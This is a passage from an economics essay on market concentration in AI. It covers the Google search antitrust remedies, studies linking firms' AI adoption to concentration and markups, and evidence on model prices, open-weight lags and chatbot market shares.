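Google won the web search market with a better product and then kept it partly by other means. In the late 1990s, people could choose among AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and several other search engines. Vaheesan (2026), who works for an institute that supported the government's case against Google, nonetheless writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google captured the market by making a superior tool. By 2020, Google handled about 90 percent of US searches.

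Every search gives a search engine a little information about the quality of its results. If most people who type a certain phrase skip the first result and click on the third, the engine can change the order. Any search engine sees common phrases often enough to learn from them, but a small one might see a rare phrase only once or twice a year. Google therefore had more data to learn from than its smaller rivals.

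Google also paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* puts these payments, to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, at tens of billions of dollars a year. The defaults brought Google more searches, which improved its results and increased its advertising revenue, and that revenue paid for more default agreements. This resembles the data loop in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of tipping, except that contracts helped to keep it going.

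The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), the court ruled on August 5, 2024, that Google had used exclusive contracts to illegally monopolise the markets for general search and for the text advertisements beside search results. The contracts kept rivals from collecting the searches they needed to compete and discouraged others from investing or entering. US law forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but not simply having one, so the ruling does not establish how large Google's share would have been without the contracts.

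Judge Amit Mehta then set the remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2. The opinion bars Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant or AI chatbot, Gemini. Google may not refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that declines to install these products, and it may not make payments conditional on keeping them in place for more than a year. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its results, and sell them search results and advertisements while they develop their own technology.

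Mehta rejected the harsher measures. He did not require Google to sell Chrome or provide for a possible later sale of the Android operating system, so the company avoided a break-up like AT&T's in the 1980s. Google could also keep paying for default placement, because Mehta expected a ban to seriously harm the companies that receive the money. He set the restrictions to last six years, after the government had asked for up to ten and Google for three.

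Generative AI strongly influenced this decision. No witness at the trial that led to the 2024 ruling described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for, although Mehta found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. Google argued that competition in AI was already strong and that further restrictions would unfairly hold the company back. The government feared that Google would come to dominate chatbots as it had dominated search, and Mehta included Gemini in the restrictions partly for that reason. He also noted that no rival had taken market share from Google in search and that no new competitor had entered the market.

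Critics disagree about whether the remedies go too far or not far enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that they still largely allow the payments for default placement, which were central to the case. AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* objects to the data sharing, arguing that if rivals need Google's data to compete, Google must owe its success to more than its default placement. But Google may have collected much of that data because it was the default, so the two causes are hard to separate.

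Both sides appealed. Federal and state enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

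The length of the Google search case is a problem for Beraja and Buera's advice to wait, which works only if the government can act effectively once a market has become concentrated. The government sued after Google had spent about a decade using contracts to make its search engine the default, and six years later the courts have still not settled the remedy. Meanwhile, the most serious challenge to Google has come from chatbots, a different kind of product that Google also sells.

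### Would a crash help the largest firms?

Some of the enormous sums invested in AI may never pay off. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had already warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of the compute for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

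Start-ups that lose money depend on investors, who tend to stop funding them in a crash. A company with large profits from advertising or cloud computing could keep spending, hire the start-ups' staff and buy their data centres cheaply.

The railroads fit the first part of this story. After Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, more than 100 American railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). More crashes came in the early 1880s and the 1890s, and most of these busts resulted from trouble that began with the railroads, according to an interview by the journalist Derek Thompson.

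But consolidation took much longer. Bankrupt railroads usually kept running under court-appointed managers, and companies built even more track in the 1880s than in the 1870s. The largest wave of consolidation followed the crash of 1893, when bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised failed lines into bigger systems. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track. This history supports the warning that busts can lead to concentration, but it took several busts and more than 30 years, and bankers did much of the consolidating.

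The assets for sale in an AI crash would also differ from railroads. A railroad line stays useful for decades, and a second line between two small towns may never be worth building. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and models become outdated even faster. Data-centre sites and their power connections last longer, so a dominant firm may want those most. But a newcomer could buy them too, and if it paid a fraction of what a data centre cost to build, it could charge less than an established rival.

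Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could survive a crash and remain useful to later innovators. Overall, though, it argues that AI lacks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms widely.

### Leaders that fell

MySpace was the leading social network in the United States when News Corporation bought it in 2005 for $580 million. Facebook overtook it within four years, and News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million. People join a social network to be where their friends are, which had seemed to protect MySpace well. But opening a Facebook account was free, and people could keep both accounts while their friends moved across.

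The search engines that Google displaced were even easier to leave, because people could try a new one in seconds. They still can, but Google's contracts later made it the default on nearly every mobile phone, so most people had less reason to try another. An AI developer whose product becomes the default assistant on phones or in office software could have the same protection. A developer that sells mainly to programmers, who can compare models and switch, would have much less protection.

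The three big American car makers stayed dominant far longer. They still had almost 88 percent of the domestic market in 1949, according to the enthusiasts' site Indie Auto (2018), and the number of independent makers fell from six to three over the next decade. But by 2008, after decades of competition from Japanese and other foreign companies, the three sold fewer than half of the new cars and light trucks bought in the United States. The foreign companies had already grown large at home. Klepper's mechanism keeps out small newcomers but gives less protection against a company that has grown large elsewhere. In AI, such a challenger might come from China, as DeepSeek did, or from another industry, as Meta did.

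The fall of a leader does not always make a market more competitive. MySpace's dominance was temporary, but its users moved to another dominant network, Facebook, which became far larger than MySpace had ever been. In search, Google replaced a crowded field of engines with a single dominant one.

### The trouble with choosing examples

These few cases are known because of how they ended, so people can cite Google to predict monopoly or MySpace to predict competition. Klepper reduced this problem within the car industry by counting the firms that failed as well as the ones that became famous. By contrast, the almanac that Beraja and Buera used leaves out roughly four of every five car makers at the peak. But even a complete list of car makers cannot correct for choosing to study cars. To estimate the odds for AI, a researcher would have to list new industries when they began, including ones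 that stayed crowded or never grew, and then count how many ended up with a few lasting leaders.

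## Statistics on firms that use AI: do the largest gain most?

Data on many industries avoid some of the problems of hand-picked examples, and they also cover the retailers, banks and manufacturers that use AI. Economists who began studying these firms joined an older argument about why sales in so many American industries had become more concentrated since the 1980s.

### Superstar firms and the dispute over markups

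In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) gave a fairly benign explanation. Using US Economic Census data since 1982, they argued that globalisation and new technology push sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. These "superstar" firms pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, so labour's share of national income falls as they grow. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and a rival of equal size pays 50 percent. Workers receive 60 percent overall. If the rival grows to four times the other's size, workers receive 54 percent overall, although neither firm has changed the share it pays.

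If this is right, labour's share should fall most in the industries where concentration rises most. Most of the fall should come from sales moving between firms, and much less from the typical firm paying workers a smaller share. Autor and colleagues found both patterns.

The rise in US markups that De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated could mean that large firms charge more because they face less competition. But this is hard to distinguish from the effect of lower costs, because a firm that cuts its costs and keeps its price the same also has a higher markup, and its customers are no worse off.

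The markup estimates also depend on how accountants classify costs, and AI could easily shift costs from one category to another. The usual method treats "cost of goods sold", the direct costs of production in company accounts, as the cost that varies with output. Suppose a firm has sales of $100, direct costs of $60 and overheads of $30, and then replaces $10 of production labour with $10 of software that counts as overhead. The ratio of sales to direct costs rises from 1.67 to 2, although the firm's price, total costs and profit have not changed.

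Another objection is that national figures can mislead about the choices customers have. If ten equal towns have one bookshop each, and a chain opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales, the national HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,750. But in each town it falls from 10,000 to 5,000, because customers now have two shops instead of one. The economists Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported that concentration rose nationally and fell locally in US data from 1990 to 2014. The objection matters less for products such as software, which people buy from anywhere.

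### AI investment in the 2010s

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, asked whether AI was adding to concentration. There was little systematic data on what firms spent on AI, so they counted the people working on it. Using 180 million job postings, they scored about 15,000 skills by how often each appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, scored 0.9, meaning 90 percent of the postings that asked for it also mentioned a core AI skill, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then searched 535 million work profiles worldwide for the highest-scoring skills and calculated the share of AI workers at each listed US company outside the technology sector.

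Companies that increased this share more between 2010 and 2018 grew faster. An increase one standard deviation larger (a standard deviation measures how widely firms differ) was associated with about 20 percent more sales, 18 percent more employees and a 22 percent higher market value. These companies also registered more trademarks and product patents. Babina and colleagues found no improvement in sales per worker and no change in markups, so the companies seem to have grown by offering more and better products, without producing more cheaply or gaining any visible power to raise prices.

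The gains were much stronger among companies that were already large in 2010. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's share of AI workers went with an increase of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top firm's market share, depending on which other industry characteristics the comparison controlled for. The HHI rose by 120 to 180 points. Babina and colleagues repeated the test with Economic Census data, which include unlisted firms, and found an even larger rise in the HHI, but they could still measure each industry's AI investment only from its listed companies.

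Babina and colleagues tested whether AI caused the growth more thoroughly than most. Companies that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their extra growth came two to three years afterwards. They also used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of those universities' new graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5 percent, while it stayed below 0.5 percent at other universities. Companies with these ties could therefore hire AI workers more easily, and the additional AI hiring that the ties predicted was also associated with faster growth.

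This is good evidence that AI investment helped individual companies grow. No comparable test supports the results on concentration, and Babina and colleagues warn that industries that invested in AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### The link after 2019

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) extends the comparison to 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the paper in August 2026, labeled "Incomplete draft", so the numbers may still change. The paper measures AI use by the share of job postings that mention AI skills, which rose nationally from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to more than 2.5 percent in 2025. It compares changes in this share with changes in concentration among listed companies, using 88 industries for the earlier period and 86 for the later one, each with at least five listed companies.

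| Change that went with a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's AI job share | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Log HHI | +0.26 | +0.01 |
| Log markup | +0.05 | +0.04 |

A rise of 0.26 in the logarithm of the HHI means that the HHI itself increases by about 30 percent, for example from 1,500 to 1,950. After 2019, both links with concentration were close to zero, but the link with markups persisted.

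Firooz and colleagues say that their figures for 2010–2018 confirm the earlier study. The direction is the same, but their estimate for the top firm's share is about four to six times as large. Part of the difference may come from the samples and from how each team measured AI, since a standard deviation of AI job postings is not the same amount of AI as a standard deviation of AI workers.

How much the link with concentration seems to have weakened depends on the size of the early estimate. The later estimate of 0.1 points has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the data are consistent with effects from about −2.5 to +2.7 points. That range excludes another effect of 8.1 points but includes the 1.4 to 2.2 points that Babina and colleagues found for the 2010s. If their estimate is closer to the truth, the link may not have weakened.

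The link between AI use and markups also depends partly on which industries are included. When Firooz and colleagues include industries with fewer than five listed companies, the link for 2010–2018 disappears, but the link for later years remains. The missing early link agrees with Babina and colleagues' finding of no change in markups. AI use and markups may therefore have started to rise together only after 2019.

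### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which AI helps large firms first and smaller ones later. In the model, more productive firms are larger. Any firm can adopt AI by paying a fixed cost, for instance to reorganise its work and train its staff. Only firms above a certain level of productivity find this worthwhile, so the largest adopt first.

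If AI then becomes cheaper, firms that already use it will use more of it, cut their costs and expand. Some smaller firms will also find it profitable to adopt AI, and will take sales from the large ones. While AI is expensive, few smaller firms adopt it, so the large firms gain more sales than they lose and concentration rises. Once AI is cheap enough for many smaller firms to adopt it, concentration falls.

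When Firooz and colleagues set the model's parameters to resemble the US economy, the largest 10 percent of firms' share of sales peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of US businesses used AI in a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Firooz and colleagues conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration. Concentration also rises and then falls when they let firms improve AI with their own data, though one might expect this to favour large firms at every level of adoption.

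The 15 percent figure probably depends partly on the choice of measure. Firms adopt in order of size, so the first 10 percent to adopt are the largest 10 percent, and every later adopter is a competitor from outside that group. A peak somewhat above 10 percent is therefore unsurprising. Firooz and colleagues also find that the share of the largest 1 percent rises and then falls, but it may peak at a different level of adoption.

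It is also uncertain whether the United States has passed the peak. The model reproduces an adoption rate of only 15.2 percent, which puts its US economy almost exactly at the peak. Other surveys give far higher rates, which would put the peak well in the past. In one survey, senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported that about 70 percent of firms were using AI. In another, 78 percent of respondents said their organisations used it in 2024.

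The timing also fits the model poorly. Firooz and colleagues say that adoption has risen rapidly in recent years, so the US rate was probably below 15 percent for most of 2019–2025. According to the model, AI should still have been raising concentration then, but the link had already faded. This might be because some industries passed their own turning points early. The model doesn't directly show whether they did, because it compares whole economies at different levels of adoption, while the regressions compare industries.

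Markups behave differently from concentration in the model. A firm's markup is

σ/(σ − 1), where σ = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

Here q is the firm's output relative to the average, and σ measures how strongly its customers react to price. A firm with average output has a markup of 1.16, and one with ten times that output has a markup of 1.32. When AI becomes cheaper, firms that use it keep part of the saving, so the average markup keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. If adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls, the average markup eventually falls too.

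Firooz and colleagues argue that cheaper AI must have been the main cause of adoption, because markups and AI use rose together throughout 2010–2025. The weak link in the earlier period makes this less convincing. But their model shows that falling concentration need not bring prices closer to costs. For example, a small subsidy for firms that use AI reduces the largest firms' share of sales but raises the average markup.

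The model has a fixed number of firms, each of which chooses whether to use AI. No firm ever closes, so a large firm can take sales from its rivals but can't drive them out. The model is therefore useful for studying whether scale leads to dominance, but not whether dominance eliminates the alternatives.

### Firms that use AI and firms that sell it

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026) uses several firm-level datasets to separate AI users from AI developers. Firms that adopted older kinds of AI, which do not generate text or images, showed no significant increase in market power. But markups grew faster alongside AI patenting, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms sell AI. Industries where a few firms do most of the AI innovation also tend to have more concentrated sales.

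The evidence on generative AI is only descriptive. It suggests opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. The study describes a lively start-up scene among developers, with large incumbents frequently buying the start-ups.

This distinction may explain some of the disagreement about markups. A job posting for a machine-learning engineer could come from a supermarket that wants to forecast demand or from a software company that builds AI to sell. Babina and colleagues excluded technology companies and found no change in markups. Firooz and colleagues describe no such exclusion, so AI developers may account for part of the link they found.

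Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, studied a use of AI that clearly bears on market power. AI pricing systems use large amounts of data, such as current demand and competitors' prices, to estimate what customers will pay. Adams and colleagues looked for job postings that mentioned both AI skills and pricing, which made up 0.12 percent of all pricing jobs in 2010 and 1.34 percent in early 2024. Larger companies were more likely to post them. A company with 10 percent more sales in 2010 was about one percentage point more likely to adopt AI pricing later.

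Adams and colleagues then divided listed companies into three groups by number of employees in 2010. The table shows the extra growth from 2010 to 2023 associated with each additional percentage point in the share of a company's pricing jobs that were AI jobs.

| Company size in 2010 | Extra growth in sales | Extra growth in markup |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4% (not significant) | −0.2% (not significant) |
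| Medium | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Large | 3.2% | −0.2% (not significant) |

The largest companies gained most in sales, but only the medium-sized ones had clearly higher markups. Firooz and colleagues cite this study as showing increased markups "especially for large firms", but its breakdown by size does not support this. Adams and colleagues caution that the relation between size and markups depends on how one measures markups. For instance, comparing sales with wages can give a different answer from comparing sales with the cost of materials.

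Large companies may have used better price estimates mainly to win customers, for example by offering discounts only to people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That would increase their market share without increasing their average markup. Such pricing would also differ from collusion between pricing algorithms, which researchers have examined in experiments.

### What job postings and listed companies leave out

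Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found that firms using AI tend to be more productive than others, but that part of the gap reflects their technology and their workers' skills. Babina and colleagues used university ties to help separate such advantages from AI's effect on company growth in the 2010s. Firooz and colleagues have no such test for the period since 2019 and acknowledge that their correlations may not be causal.

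Job postings also measure the hiring of specialists rather than the use of AI. An accountant who pays for a chatbot subscription would count as a non-user, though this may be how small firms normally use AI. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, surveyed small and medium-sized businesses and found that most were using off-the-shelf products, though the sample was not representative. Adams and colleagues also warn that postings may miss small firms that buy AI pricing from a vendor.

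In the early 2010s, a firm that wanted to use AI often had to hire someone to build it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many firms could subscribe instead. Job postings therefore probably became a less accurate measure of AI use during the same period in which the link with concentration faded. Random errors in a measure usually pull its correlations towards zero, so measurement error could explain part of the apparent change. But the same errors would also have weakened the link with markups, which persisted.

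The search terms may also have introduced errors. Firooz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest keywords for generative AI skills and searched the full job descriptions for them. Their list includes "PPO", which stands for a method of training AI models but also for a common type of American health insurance that employers often mention among a job's benefits. It also includes "transformers", which has a different meaning in electrical engineering. Unless the search screened out these other meanings, it counted some ordinary jobs as AI jobs.

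There are still good reasons to think AI itself has become more useful to small firms. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheap cloud computing favoured large firms with plenty of data and increased concentration, while better methods of processing raw data, including those behind today's language models, helped smaller firms and reduced concentration. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) adds that generative AI has helped less experienced workers most in field experiments, and that it may let a small team do work that once required a large, highly skilled one. However, many of the OECD's examples come from press reports, and it describes them as illustrative.

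The data also leave out unlisted companies, which include most small firms. Listed companies account for only about a quarter of US employment. Firooz and colleagues' explanation depends on smaller firms catching up, but their regressions can show this only among companies large enough to be listed. If a private newcomer took half the sales of every listed company in an industry, concentration among the listed companies would not change, even though the newcomer now had half the market.

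A better test would combine tax or census records for all firms with records of what each firm spends on AI. It would show whether small firms, such as an accountant with an AI subscription, are gaining customers from larger ones.

### If all the users bought from a few suppliers

A concentrated supply of AI could change these results. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* (2026), the French competition authority found in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents. However, *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* notes that the lead in model capabilities has changed hands repeatedly and that prices have fallen.

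Firooz and colleagues' model includes AI suppliers, but it assumes that there are many of them and that each sells a slightly different product. Every supplier charges 50 percent more than its marginal cost, however many competitors it has. The number of suppliers, M, matters because users benefit from combining different products. With the paper's parameters, the effective price of AI is

P = p/√M

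where p is the price that each supplier charges. If three quarters of the suppliers disappeared, the effective price would double even if none of the others charged more.

In the model, a higher price for AI reduces adoption and moves the economy back towards the stage at which only large firms use it, but the pattern of rising and then falling concentration remains. If the United States were just past the peak in concentration, smaller firms would be the first to stop using AI, and concentration could rise again. A very large price increase might reduce concentration, because even large firms would use little AI, but everyone would lose the productivity gains.

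Real suppliers could do more damage than this, since they would not have to keep their margins at 50 percent once their rivals were gone. How they charged would also matter. An access fee of $50,000 a year is 5 percent of sales for a firm with $1 million in revenue, but only 0.005 percent for a firm with $1 billion. Such a fee would raise the fixed cost of adoption and keep small firms out. Charging by use would be easier on small firms, unless the supplier gave its largest customers big discounts.

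A supplier might also favour its own products over its customers'. For example, a developer with its own AI legal assistant might give that product its newest model months before offering the model to other legal software companies. Firooz and colleagues' model leaves this out, so its prediction that smaller firms will catch up depends on those firms getting AI on roughly the same terms as large ones.

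Concentration among firms that use AI would also be a poor measure of a dominant supplier's power. If a thousand law firms of equal size rented the same model, their market would have an HHI of just 10, even if the supplier took most of their profits.

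## Prices, entry and market shares in the sale of AI models

AI developers rarely publish their sales, but their prices are public and a few marketplaces report how much customers use each model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined two of these sources to study business customers. Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model, with usage billed by the token.

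The researchers collected prices and usage for hundreds of models from OpenRouter. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of its recent usage was for programming. The researchers also used records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which has more established customers. These records run from July 2023 to June 2025 and show which models each firm used, but OpenAI's were the only widely used models Azure offered. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon.

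### New sellers and new leaders

During 2025, the number of developers with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models. Ten developers sold closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, and that number had not changed since April. The number of companies that run models for customers grew even faster, from 27 to 90, mainly because anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model.

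The leading developer changed several times. Anthropic had about half of all usage early in the year, Google overtook it with just over 40 percent, and xAI took customers from both in late August with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had been on the market in February.

Counting models exaggerates the turnover, though, because customers can switch to a new model from the same company. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became the leading model after its release in February 2025, but usage of the company's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little.

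Usage is also more concentrated within each kind of work than overall. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation. The translation market may still be easy to enter. Its customers use the least capable models of any group and pay only about 17 cents per million input tokens, so dozens of developers could probably serve them.

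The OECD found similar growth over a longer period. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models from 22 to 453. The number of developers with a model on what the OECD calls the economic frontier, where no other model offers the same quality for less money, rose from two to eight in three years. Models usually stay on the frontier for only a few months.

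A developer can reach this frontier with a mediocre model if the price is low enough. Of eight developers on it, two might therefore be competing to build the best model and six to offer the cheapest adequate one. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it.

### How far prices have fallen

All the estimates show a steep fall in prices, but they differ widely in size. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which would be about 169-fold over two years. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between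 January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year.

A customer's costs may not fall at any of these rates. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models as the old ones became cheaper. But in December 2025, about 90 percent of usage went to models that scored 0.6 or less on an index of benchmark results, while the top model scored above 0.7. This supports the argument that fast followers can satisfy most customers.

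Developers of closed models seldom cut a model's price after launch. Weighted by usage, the price of a closed model changed in only 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. Closed developers tend to keep each model at its launch price and sell its successor for about the same amount, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Customers get a better model for the same money, so developers may be competing on quality. But strong price competition would probably force them to cut prices more often.

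### Cheap models that customers pass over

At the same benchmark score, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. One might expect them to take most of the market, but Demirer and colleagues found that they had only a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in January 2025. Their share rose to 45 percent in August and fell back to a quarter by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30 percent, which does not fit the August figure.)

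Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined this puzzle with data from the same service, which they say handles just under 1 percent of the market. Closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens, at about six times the price of open-weight models. That difference in price gives them an even larger share of revenue:

(80 × 6) / (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) = 96 percent

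Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more than some open-weight model and scored lower on benchmarks. They calculated that if every customer of such a model switched to the better and cheaper one, average prices would fall by more than 70 percent. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025, though other methods of scaling gave $20 billion to $48 billion.

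They suggest several reasons why customers don't switch, including the cost of changing suppliers, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they cannot tell from their data which of these matter. Closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. If so, part of the $24.8 billion is a fair price for better service, and the true savings would be smaller. Extrapolating from OpenRouter's customers is also risky because they are unusual, and the other 99 percent of the market might choose differently.

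Customers respond only weakly to price, even when differences in quality cannot explain why. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that cut its price by 10 percent gained only about 12 percent more usage in the short run, so its revenue barely changed. Even some of that increase may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the host for the customer. It is less surprising that hosts charge very different prices for the same model when cutting prices gains them so little revenue.

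Businesses became more willing to use cheap models in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By August, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled in late March.

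In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work. Alternatives can therefore disappear for political as well as economic reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington has so far debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

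### The gap at the frontier

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had almost equally capable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, with 166 points. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

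Google's October score was eight points below the new record. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models also trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points in the first months of 2026. It estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. As of December 3, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

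Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October matched the closed models from about half a year earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months.

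These estimates use different tests, so they cannot show precisely whether the gap is widening. They roughly agree with Goldstein and Salib's claim that followers arrive about six months after the leaders, though on general benchmarks the followers are often faster. The followers have not overtaken the leaders. On a different index that Mozilla examined in September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Customers who can wait a few months have many more sellers to choose from than those who need the best model.

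### Consumer chatbots

Consumers choose among fewer popular products, and ChatGPT is far ahead. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May 2026, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported these figures in *ChatGPT全球市占率首度跌破50%，AI助手市场进入“三强鼎立”* (2026). ChatGPT's share was 46.4 percent, below half for the first time, as Hale (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

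The squares of the three shares add up to an HHI of at least 3,000, compared with Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for OpenRouter two months later. Counting monthly users overstates the smaller products' share of use, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

In September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of website and mobile app sessions across six chatbots, and no rival reached 10 percent, according to the firm Graphite's analysis of data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). ChatGPT's share alone would put the HHI above 6,500.

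Dividing the sessions by Sensor Tower's user numbers gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures are four months apart and come from different companies, but it suggests that many of Gemini's users use it only occasionally.

Payments are probably the best guide to which products people value. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used credit and debit card records for 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for at least one AI product from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic, so OpenAI had about five in six of the paying customers.

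| What the estimate counts | Date | ChatGPT or OpenAI | A leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users worldwide | May 2026 | 46% | Gemini, 28% |
| Website and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | None above 10% |
| US consumers who pay for AI | April 2026 | About 83% | Anthropic, about 17% |

The direction of change also depends on the measure. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the data firm Apptopia in which ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026. Its share of website visits fell from about 76 to 52 percent in the year to May, according to the marketing agency Salience, which also used Similarweb data. Graphite's higher figure for sessions includes apps, where people may use ChatGPT more, and leaves out some rivals, such as Meta AI.

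Much of ChatGPT's lost share went to Google's Gemini. 金融界 attributes Gemini's rise to its integration with Google's other products, so the new competition comes partly from the company that already dominates web search. The consultancy Fideres cites figures in which the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. If those figures are right, the leading group's hold on the market grew even as ChatGPT lost share.

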